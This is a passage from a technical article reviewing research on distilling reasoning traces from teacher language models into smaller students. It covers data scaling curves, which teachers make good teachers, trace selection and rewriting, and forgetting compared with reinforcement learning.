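after rescaling both logarithms to have the same spread. They got a = 4.8 and b = 2.6, and conclude that new questions help more. The equation fits closely (R² = 0.989), but it has three free numbers and only seven data points. The rescaling also means that a and b are gains per standard deviation, so they depend on how widely the researchers happened to vary each quantity and don't tell a developer what a doubling would bring. It's fair to conclude that both kinds of growth work. The advice to prefer new questions is weaker, and Liu and colleagues themselves recommend more traces per question once new questions become hard to find.

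Their best student scored 62.0% on AIME 2024 and 48.4% on AIME 2025. A stronger one came from OpenMathReasoning, another NVIDIA dataset, which specialises in mathematics and takes its problems from public forums and competition sites. OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, trained on it through fine-tuning alone, scored 74.8% and 61.2%, according to figures that Liu and colleagues collected. It beat OpenThinker3-7B on both tests, which suggests that students of this size could still gain more from traces.

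Extra traces help less if reinforcement learning follows distillation. Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to students trained on their fifth and seventh datasets. The student trained on more data began 6.6 points ahead on AIME 2024 and finished 1.6 points ahead. A developer who already plans to do reinforcement learning may therefore gain little from another million traces.

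### Why hard problems need more data

An average score hides large differences between problems. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* sorts the AIME 2024 problems into four tiers and measures how a student's accuracy on each tier changes with the amount of training data. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was trained on 50 to 20,000 correct R1 traces.

| Tier | Untrained student | About 1,000 traces | Far more traces |
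|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Over 50% | – | – |
| Medium | About 10% | About 90% | – |
| Hard | – | About 25% | Levels off at about 65% |
| Extremely hard | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

Performance on medium problems improved in a jump, which required at least 500 traces from R1. The traces could come from any branch of mathematics but couldn't be the shortest ones. A student trained only on calculus or only on number theory did about as well as one trained on everything. Careful selection made little difference, and even training problems chosen to resemble the test problems beat a random set by only about one point.

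On hard problems, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of traces. The researchers attribute this to the number of steps in a solution. A student that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step solution in 36% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 67%. The researchers also split one geometry problem into four parts. LIMO solved each of the first three at least 87.5% of the time but the last only 25% of the time. The product of the four rates is 19%, and LIMO solved the full problem in 12.5% of its attempts. QwQ-32B solved the last part 87.5% of the time and the full problem 75% of the time.

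This also helps answer whether traces reveal an ability or teach one. A student that can do each step some of the time has the ability in one sense, but it needs many more examples to complete long solutions reliably.

One weakness of the tiers is that the researchers defined them partly by how s1.1 and LIMO performed, so it is unsurprising that students trained on a thousand traces do well on the medium problems. The 65% ceiling on hard problems is also less certain than the improvement leading up to it, because the largest datasets (114,000 and about 1 million traces) belong to two Open Thoughts models with their own mixes of questions. QwQ-32B, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, exceeded the ceiling, as did a model that could run Python code. The "extremely hard" tier reflects the limits of models in early 2025.

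### Curves from 2026

Two curves from late 2026 seem to point in opposite directions, one flattening near 90,000 examples and the other still rising at 360,000.

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) reports gains that flatten as the dataset grows. Zhu, Wang and Shen had a student model attempt problems, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to correct its mistakes, and kept the correction whose opening steps the student was most likely to generate itself. As the dataset grew from 16,500 to 88,900 examples, the average score on five mathematics tests rose from 71.8% to 79.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.9% to 80.6% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Llama gained only 0.3 and 0.4 points from the last two increases in data. Three runs at full size with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.4, so those last gains are too small to distinguish from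 chance.

Four of the five tests consist of school-level word problems, on which Llama scores 86% to 93%, so part of the flattening is a ceiling. But on MATH, the fifth, it reached only 46.2%, and other traces take the same model much further. Guha and colleagues trained it on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples and it scored 83.8% on MATH-500, up from 43.2%. The curve had flattened for that particular kind of data while the student could still learn a great deal. (Llama's large gain here also qualifies the earlier finding that it benefited little from 17,000 R1 traces. A student with weaker pretraining may simply need more of them.)

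Adding traces can improve a model on the tasks it was trained for while barely changing its performance on closely related ones. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with answers but no reasoning. This specialist then wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers trained a fresh Qwen3-8B on the traces that reached correct answers. On the 14 chemistry tasks it had trained for, the student's score rose throughout as traces were added, from 19.3% untrained to 32.5% with 360,000 traces. Its score on other chemistry tests hardly moved, and its scores in mathematics, code and general reasoning fell slightly. The student also outscored the specialist that taught it, which reached 29.6%, perhaps because the filter had removed the specialist's wrong answers.

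Very small students may not benefit from more data. In Luo, Jin and colleagues' *AgentArk* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student learned from transcripts of several models debating a problem. Its accuracy fluctuated as the number of traces grew, and fell on some tests. Debate transcripts are more complex than ordinary traces, so the student's size may not be the only cause. But adding more debaters modestly improved an 8-billion-parameter student and didn't improve the small one.

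### A scaling law for distillation

For pretraining, developers can predict how a model will improve before they train it. The usual formula is

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where L is the cross-entropy, the model's average loss per token on new text. N is its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, and researchers estimate the remaining constants from a series of smaller training runs.

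Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, extended this to students that learn from a teacher's probabilities during pretraining. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their law has these variables:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L_S | The student's cross-entropy, which the law predicts |
| N_S, D_S | The student's parameters and the tokens it learns from |
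| N_T, D_T | The teacher's parameters and the tokens it trained on |
| L_T | The teacher's cross-entropy |

The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss (L_T), so the student's loss can be predicted from L_T, the student's size (N_S) and the amount of data used for distillation (D_S). A better teacher produces a better student until the teacher gets too far ahead of what the student can learn. Beyond that point the student gets worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. With enough data, distillation does no better than ordinary pretraining. It is more efficient only below a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. For a developer who needs a single student and has no teacher, pretraining the student directly is more efficient.

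There are good reasons to doubt that this law applies to reasoning traces. The students it describes start from random parameters, so it has no variable for what a base model already knows, even though two base models of equal size can respond very differently to the same traces. Those students also receive the teacher's probability for every possible next token, while trace fine-tuning provides only the token the teacher wrote. L_T measures how well the teacher predicts ordinary web text, which is a poor guide to how well it reasons.

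The law is also limited because it predicts loss, and a lower loss on traces need not mean a higher benchmark score. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeated passes over the training data increased loss on unseen traces but improved accuracy on AIME and GPQA. A developer who used that loss to choose the number of passes would have stopped too early. For now, the practical way to predict how scores will grow with more traces is to train on several small samples and extrapolate, though the dips and jumps in OpenThoughts' curves suggest that such predictions are uncertain.

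### How 817 examples could beat 114,000

LIMO reports that training on its 817 examples gave better results than training on 114,000 R1 traces. This doesn't contradict the curves showing that performance rises up to a million traces, because the 817 examples were not a sample of the 114,000. The two datasets contained different questions and were selected differently.

Open Thoughts scored 16 points higher on AIME 2024 than LIMO's developers did with the same student model and the same 114,000 traces. Training settings are probably the main explanation, though nobody has established which setting caused the gap. The number of passes over the data can make a difference that large. In experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, Olmo 3 averaged 17.3% on AIME and GPQA after two passes over 3,200 traces, and 33.3% after eight passes over the same traces.

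Data quality matters too, and a small good dataset can beat a large bad one. The old and new OpenThoughts datasets differ by 25 points at about 100,000 examples, which is as much as a 25-fold increase in data adds on the AIME 2024 curve. But this doesn't favour small datasets as such, because a developer can select carefully and still collect a million traces. On a 7-billion-parameter student, samples of OpenThoughts3 also did better than the s1.1 and LIMO datasets at comparable sizes.

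The size of the student explains why the small datasets looked so good. In Open Thoughts' re-test of 32-billion-parameter students, s1.1, trained on 1,000 R1 traces, scored 64.7% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's student, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 76.7%. That is a gain of about 4 points for each tenfold increase in data, compared with 17.5 for the 7-billion-parameter student. The 4-point figure is rough because the question mixes differ, and DeepSeek's student was already close to R1's own score. Still, the smaller student needed somewhere between 100,000 and 1.2 million traces to match the score the larger one reached with 1,000.

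Because the slope is so shallow, a test of 30 problems can easily miss the benefit of more data. LIMO's reported lead over training on the 114,000 traces is two problems, and the difference between training on s1's full pool of 59,000 and on its curated thousand was not statistically significant. The benefit is visible on the hard AIME problems, where students trained on about a thousand traces solved 25% and those trained on the largest datasets solved 65%.

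## Why the strongest teacher is not always the best

Several experiments since 2025 have found that a better teacher does not always make a better student. A model that solves more problems writes more correct traces and can demonstrate methods that a weaker model lacks. But how much a student learns also depends heavily on how well the traces suit it, and the teacher's own score is a poor guide to that. Anyone who wants to copy reasoning ability therefore does not necessarily need access to the strongest reasoning model available.

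### Comparing teachers

At the last stage of the OpenThoughts pipeline, Guha and colleagues compared three teachers by training a 7-billion-parameter student on each one's traces. The table shows the student's average score on eight benchmarks for each teacher.

| Teacher | Trained on code questions | Trained on mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| R1 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
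| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0% | 30.6% |

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The student trained on QwQ's mathematics traces averaged 7 points higher in mathematics than the one trained on R1's, but 4 points lower in code. The student trained on Phi's code traces scored 0.5% on the code benchmarks, where the untrained model averages about 17%. Such a steep fall probably means the student's output was unusable in some way, not just badly reasoned.

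QwQ and the student both come from the Qwen team, so QwQ's style may simply have been close to the student's own. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial check through a larger experiment with 11 teachers and five students. Each teacher solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each student on each set of traces. They averaged the students' scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. The table shows eight of the teachers and four of the students.

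| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 77.2% | 26.7% | 58.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2% | 71.8% | 22.0% | 53.4% | 26.4% |
| R1 | 91.1% | 77.1% | 28.1% | 55.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 66.7% | 15.2% | 47.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 28.2% | 61.9% | 33.3% |
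| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 77.4% | 27.1% | 61.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 74.6% | 26.5% | 61.2% | 34.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7% | 54.1% | 14.5% | 40.2% | 18.2% |

The highest-scoring teacher wasn't the best one for any student. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was a poor teacher for all of them. The Llama student scored 15.2% after training on its traces and 28.2% after training on those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has a thirtieth of the parameters and scores about the same as GPT-OSS-120B. Phi was the worst teacher for every student, as it had been for OpenThoughts.

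QwQ was a better teacher than R1 for all four Qwen students and a point worse for Llama, so having a teacher and student from the same model family may explain part of the OpenThoughts result. It can't be the whole explanation, because every Qwen student did worse with Qwen3-235B-Thinking as its teacher than with R1.

Yang and colleagues measured how well teachers' own scores predict their students' scores using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.23. It was 0.49 for the largest student, Qwen3-14B, and about zero for the smallest. A teacher's number of parameters was almost uncorrelated with its students' scores (0.01).

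### What makes a trace suitable

If a student already gives every token in a trace a probability near 100%, the loss is close to zero and training changes almost nothing. A trace full of tokens to which the student assigns very low probability produces a large loss and large parameter changes, but the student has no related behaviour for those changes to strengthen. It probably memorises the wording without learning a method it can use on another problem.

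The useful traces lie between these extremes, and Yang and colleagues look for them with two numbers per token. Surprisal is −log of the probability that the student gives the token, the same quantity that trace fine-tuning adds up as its loss. Rank is the token's place when the student's whole vocabulary is sorted by probability, so the student's first choice has rank 1. A suitable trace has high surprisal and low ranks. It departs from what the student would usually write, but its tokens were among the student's leading alternatives. Their measure is

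rank-surprisal ratio = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

where both sums run over the tokens of the trace, and a lower ratio is better. The cap of 100 stops a few very unfamiliar tokens, whose ranks can run into the thousands, from dominating the sum.

Suppose a student has to find the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰ and has worked out the last digits of the first few powers. One teacher's trace carries on multiplying by 7, as the student would have done anyway. A second points out that the digits repeat every four powers. A third invokes Euler's theorem in notation the student has rarely seen. These are invented figures for the first three tokens of each continuation:

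| Next step | Student's probabilities | Ranks | Total surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep multiplying | 90%, 80%, 95% | 1, 1, 1 | 0.38 | 7.9 |
| Digits repeat | 10%, 50%, 15% | 3, 1, 2 | 4.89 | 1.2 |
| Euler's theorem | 0.1%, 2%, 0.05% | 60, 9, 250 | 18.42 | 9.2 |

The first trace gets a bad ratio because its surprisal, the denominator, is almost zero, and the third because its ranks are poor. A developer who selected for high probability would have picked the first trace, the one the student learns least from.

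Ratios for real traces vary much less. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, traces from Qwen3-8B had a ratio of 2.89 and brought it to 52.0%, while traces from GPT-OSS-20B had a ratio of 3.83 and brought it to 42.7%. Traces from Mistral's Magistral-Small had lower surprisal than either set but produced a weaker student than Qwen3-8B's did.

Across the 11 teachers, the ratio's correlation with student scores averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. But a quality score that counts certain words, much as LIMO's developers did, reached 0.65 without using any information about the student. The ratio's correlation falls to 0.70 if the cap is either lowered from 100 to 50 or removed. If the researchers chose 100 because it worked best on these pairs, 0.86 is probably too high an estimate for new ones.

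Students scored 6 to 8 points higher when the researchers used the ratio to pick one of the 33 traces available for each problem than when they picked at random. Training each student on traces from its best single teacher worked almost as well. Selecting by ratio gained at most 1.2 points over this, and did worse with Qwen3-4B. In another test, the researchers calculated the ratio on 200 traces from each of six teachers to choose one teacher per student. This selected Qwen3-30B-Thinking for all five students, and it was the best choice for three of them. It was also the strongest of the six, so simply picking the strongest teacher would have led to the same choice.

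### Small students and long traces

The length of a reasoning trace can matter as much as which model wrote it. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to problems from a 7,500-problem training set. They compared long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. A second comparison used two chat models as teachers, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The researchers kept only problems that both teachers had solved. The table gives the Qwen students' averages on five mathematics tests.

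| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Short traces worked better for students with up to 3 billion parameters, and long traces worked better for those with 7 billion or more. Among the Llama students, the change came at about the same size. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The evidence about teacher size is weaker, since the small teacher was clearly better only for the very smallest students, and both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large one.

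Their remedy is to mix the data. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, better than with either kind alone. Mixing traces from large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8%. The student trained on long traces wrote about 3,400 tokens per answer and sometimes repeated itself without stopping. When trained on the mixture of long and short traces, it wrote about 1,250 tokens and still tried alternative approaches.

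The researchers suspect that small students lack the mathematical knowledge to follow long traces. The gap was smaller in a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than in a general model of the same size, which supports this explanation. Two passes over the data may also have been too few for the students to learn to finish long responses, a problem Kopiczko and colleagues had seen. The gap isn't a fixed limit on small models, since DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student solved new AIME problems after training on far more long traces.

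### Fitting the traces to the student

By late 2026, researchers were changing a teacher's traces to suit a particular student, as well as choosing among them. Luo and colleagues do this with the rewriter that removes abandoned lines of reasoning from R1's traces. In training, the rewriter receives a higher reward when the student's predictions for the new wording are close to its own, and no reward if an abandoned step remains. It rewrote 8,819 of 30,000 traces. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.8% on six mathematics tests after training on the original traces and 54.2% after training on the rewritten set.

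Replacing the traces that had abandoned steps with other R1 traces without any gave 52.7%, so most of the gain came from the rewriting. It is less clear how much of the gain depends on fitting the traces to the individual student. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student gained 2.5 points from traces rewritten for it, and 1.6 points from traces rewritten by a rewriter trained to suit Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhu and colleagues start from the student's own mistakes and vary the kind of help the teacher gives. If the student keeps giving the same wrong answer, the teacher addresses that misconception in several ways. If the wrong answers differ each time, the teacher writes a complete, structured solution. From the correct candidates, the researchers then keep the one whose first eight sentences after the mistake are most probable under the student model. On the same problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 75.9% with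 the teacher's ordinary solutions, 76.6% with randomly chosen corrections and 79.0% with the selected ones. In a separate test with the DeepSeek-Math student, replacing the DeepSeek-V3.2 teacher with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash added only 0.4 points.

Every candidate here corrects something the student got wrong, so even the most probable one contains a step the student had missed. Selecting for high probability therefore only seems to conflict with the finding that probable traces teach little.

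*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to questions whose answers require combining facts from several passages. The student writes four drafts. A second model revises the best one, using the known answer to repair it if the student got the question wrong. The researchers then keep the candidate that leads a frozen copy of the student to assign the highest probability to the correct answer. The table shows exact-match accuracy for Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, the benchmark it trained for, and on a related one, 2WikiMultiHopQA.

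| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Student's own traces, chosen by probability | 54.6% | 60.0% |
| Student's own traces, chosen by rank-surprisal ratio | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| Revised and repaired drafts | 58.4% | 68.6% |
| Same method, but the second model doesn't see the draft | 55.4% | 48.3% |

When the second model could not see the student's draft, the student scored 20 points lower on the related benchmark, which put it below its untrained score. Starting from the student's own draft evidently mattered more than the quality of the second model's prose. With a different second model that repaired slightly more drafts successfully, the student's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell to 62.4%.

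### Incomplete reasoning

A developer may be able to get only part of a teacher's reasoning. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, tested how this affects a student that operates websites. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,322 successful attempts by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at tasks on self-hosted sites such as a forum and a shop. Each action came with a block of reasoning, averaging about 1,000 characters, which they then shortened or removed.

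| Reasoning in the training data | Success on 381 WebArena tasks |
|---|---|
| Untrained student | 31.0% |
| Complete | 41.5% |
| Removed | 33.6% |
| Cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |

Students trained on truncated reasoning did worse than the one trained without any, probably because they learned to break off mid-thought and act anyway. The student trained on reasoning cut to 250 characters failed 26 more tasks than the one trained without reasoning. The difference at 500 characters was only ten tasks and could be chance. In the s1 experiment, truncated traces had taught a different bad habit, being slow to stop.

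Letting Gemini think for longer also produced a worse student, at 24.4%. Lù and Reddy suggest that Gemini did more of its reasoning internally and showed only a summary. If so, the summaries from closed models that hide their traces may be worse training data than the answers alone.

The same experiments partly support the assumption that a stronger teacher is better. An earlier student model scored 36.2% when trained on Gemini 3 Pro's attempts, 27.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 24.9% on those of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. These results follow the order of the teachers' success on the training tasks, but not their order on WebArena itself, where 3.1 Pro scores slightly higher than 3 Pro. Success on the training tasks may therefore be a better guide to choosing a teacher than benchmark scores.

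### What follows for copying

For most of these students, a developer would have gained little or nothing from access to the highest-scoring teacher. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B are open-weight models that cost far less to run than R1, and they often produced better students. The rewriter for Qwen2.5-7B had only 7 billion parameters. Keeping the best model's traces secret therefore gives limited protection when a weaker open model can solve the same problems.

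Selecting and rewriting traces can't supply a solution that no available teacher has found. Zhu and colleagues drop a problem from the training set when their teacher fails to solve it. The teachers in the 55-pair experiment scored 71% to 92% on the tests, so it compared models that could all solve most of the test problems. On problems that only one frontier model can solve, access to that model would still be decisive. Using a good small teacher also doesn't remove the need for a strong model, since Qwen3-8B itself learned from larger Qwen3 models.

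The advantage of a modest teacher may shrink as students grow. The largest student in that experiment had 14 billion parameters, and its results followed the teachers' strength more closely than the 3-billion-parameter student's did. The strongest teacher might be the best one for a student with several hundred billion parameters, but none of these comparisons included a student that large.

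## What a distilled model keeps and what it loses

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), an early study of copying, found that student models picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. The students had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from public sources. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the students scored far below ChatGPT's 31 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

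| Training data | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 trivia questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on broad conversations made both students worse at recalling facts but more convincing in tone. GPT-4 judged the tone of 98% of their answers authoritative, up from 57% before training, and crowd workers without expert knowledge often missed the errors. Narrow imitation worked much better, and training on the 6,000 trivia questions closed 64% of the 13-billion-parameter student's gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take an enormous dataset, and that improving base models was a better use of effort.

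Reasoning traces did better two years later, partly because they are a form of narrow imitation, in which developers both train and test on mathematics. Base models had also improved a great deal. A trace also gives a student more to reuse, because the steps in a worked solution apply to many other problems, while the answer to a trivia question supplies only one fact. These results are consistent with the 2023 finding about knowledge, and the students distilled from R1 show the same weakness.

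### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning. Roughly 395,000 of the samples were mathematics, 211,000 were code and 178,000 were general tasks such as writing and factual questions. Science and logic had only about 10,000 each. These are the scores that *DeepSeek-R1* reports:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
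|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1 (671B) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The fraction of R1's performance that a student kept is the student's score divided by R1's. Guessing scores 25% on GPQA, so the last column subtracts 25 points from both scores before dividing.

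| Student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPQA Diamond, above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 36% | 47% | 19% |

With scores corrected for guessing, both students lost more of R1's performance in science than in mathematics. Without the correction, the smallest student appears to retain more in science, but its GPQA score is only nine points above chance.

The likely reason is that AIME problems need long, careful working but little knowledge beyond school mathematics, while GPQA questions depend on specialised scientific facts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already has the school mathematics. But a model has to store the scientific facts in its parameters, mostly during pretraining, and science made up just 1.3% of the distillation data. This would also explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama beats the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on GPQA while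 scoring slightly lower on AIME.

However, DeepSeek sampled the reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1, which makes that version a better baseline than the final R1. It scored 74.0% on AIME 2024 and 70.7% on GPQA Diamond. The 32-billion-parameter student kept 98% of that AIME score and 88% of that GPQA score.

### Reinforcement learning instead of distillation, or after it

DeepSeek also tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model could perform as well without a teacher model. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for over 10,000 steps, about as many as it used for R1-Zero.

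| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek had even less success applying reinforcement learning to smaller models. Early in the project, its own models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to improve a small model, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

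The 25-point gap on AIME depends on the training recipe, though. QwQ-32B, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning at the same size, did better on hard AIME problems than students trained on R1's traces. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways. It scored 55.7% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 52.0% after training on traces from Qwen3-32B. They used a newer base model and a much smaller dataset than DeepSeek did, so a teacher may help less when the base model is strong.

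A developer can also do both. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning would substantially improve its six students but left that to others. Its record of how R1 itself developed gives some idea of what to expect, because the company alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and tested the model after each step. (AlpacaEval measures the quality of chat responses, and SimpleQA the recall of short facts.)

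| Version | Latest training step | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces | 59.0% | 66.1% | 50.1% | 17.8% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 55.8% | 28.2% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 24.9% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 71.5% | 87.6% | 30.1% |

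The last round of training added less than two points on AIME and almost nothing on GPQA, while chat quality rose by 25 points. DeepSeek attributes the small reasoning gains to the reinforcement learning it had done in earlier steps.

A student with more room to improve can gain more. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, gained about 13 points on AIME 2024. But when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested academic attempts to improve DeepSeek's smallest student in this way, only one of the improvements held up.

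### Forgetting outside the training subject

A small student may do badly at a task because it is small, or because distillation damaged a skill it once had. Researchers can tell these causes apart by training copies of one model with different methods. Huan and colleagues did this with two copies of their 14-billion-parameter model, both trained only on mathematics problems. One learned from correct traces generated by Qwen3-32B, and the other from a reward for correct answers.

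| Average score | Base model | Trace fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (4 tests) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Non-reasoning (4 tests) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

Size can't explain the fall in the last row. The fine-tuned copy got much better at planning tasks but worse on LiveCodeBench (29.7% to 21.9%) and far worse at following instructions (69.2% to 42.3%). Long reasoning wasn't the only cause, because a third copy, trained on short answers from the same teacher, was just as bad at following instructions. In a wider survey of more than 20 published reasoning models, Huan and colleagues found the same contrast between models trained on traces and models trained with reinforcement learning.

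Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model more than it needs to. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it generated itself, and this mostly shifted the probabilities of logical connectives such as "but" and "so". Fine-tuning on a teacher's text shifted the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task, and moved the model's output much further from the original model's on every kind of question.

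Some of this loss may be less serious than it looks. The fine-tuned copy scored 2.3% on a test of spotting made-up statements, which is far too low to reflect knowledge alone. It probably didn't give its answers in the form the test expected. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on another model's mathematics traces scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give about 10%. A developer could fix a formatting problem much more easily than restore lost knowledge.

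Hou and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is also unfair to fine-tuning. In their reinforcement learning run, the model made eight attempts at each problem, but a typical fine-tuned student sees only one solution. They therefore gave their students more data, in steps:

1. With one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in total, students matched the reinforcement learning model in mathematics but fell behind it on 12 tests of general reasoning.
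2. With as many correct solutions as the reinforcement learning run had produced, about 39,000, they nearly caught up.
3. With as many attempts as that run had used in total, 138,000 including wrong ones, they did as well or better.

Forgetting also depended on the source of the traces. Traces from a copy of the student trained with reinforcement learning preserved general skills better than traces from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and mixing the two gave the best results. So learning from traces doesn't inevitably cause forgetting. But a developer who distils to skip reinforcement learning won't have a copy of the student trained that way, and is left with the kind of traces that caused more forgetting.

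Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) repeats the comparison with a shared base model and dataset and again finds that fine-tuning sometimes causes forgetting while reinforcement learning does not. However, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that identical reinforcement learning on mathematics changed the performance of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many other tasks. Fine-tuning on traces made the Gemma model worse at everything outside mathematics, while the Qwen model improved in knowledge and planning but got worse elsewhere. How much a model forgets seems to depend on the base model as much as on the training method.

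Evidence on factual recall is weaker. Dev2 and Dev3 are versions of R1 of the same size. Dev3, which was trained on Dev2's traces, scored 3.3 points lower than Dev2 on SimpleQA. Its score of 24.9% matches that of DeepSeek-V3, whose fine-tuning data supplied much of Dev3's non-reasoning material. But Dev3 scored 2.7 points higher than Dev2 on a Chinese version of the test. So fine-tuning on traces doesn't clearly erase facts. Its main limitation is that it doesn't supply facts a smaller student never learned.

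### New problems and long tasks

A student that had memorised solutions instead of learning to reason should score much lower on problems it hadn't seen. Huan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models allow a rough check, because AIME 2025 took place shortly before their base model was released.

| 14B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.0% | 9.3% | 72% |
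| Trace fine-tuning | 52.0% | 37.0% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 38.0% | 68% |

All three lost about the same share of their scores, so the newer exam was probably just harder for them. R1 held up better, with 75% on AIME 2025, but DeepSeek's figure covers only 15 problems, and R1 is almost fifty times as large. A more demanding test would change the numbers or conditions in familiar problems, which would reveal whether a model has memorised a solution but can't adapt it.

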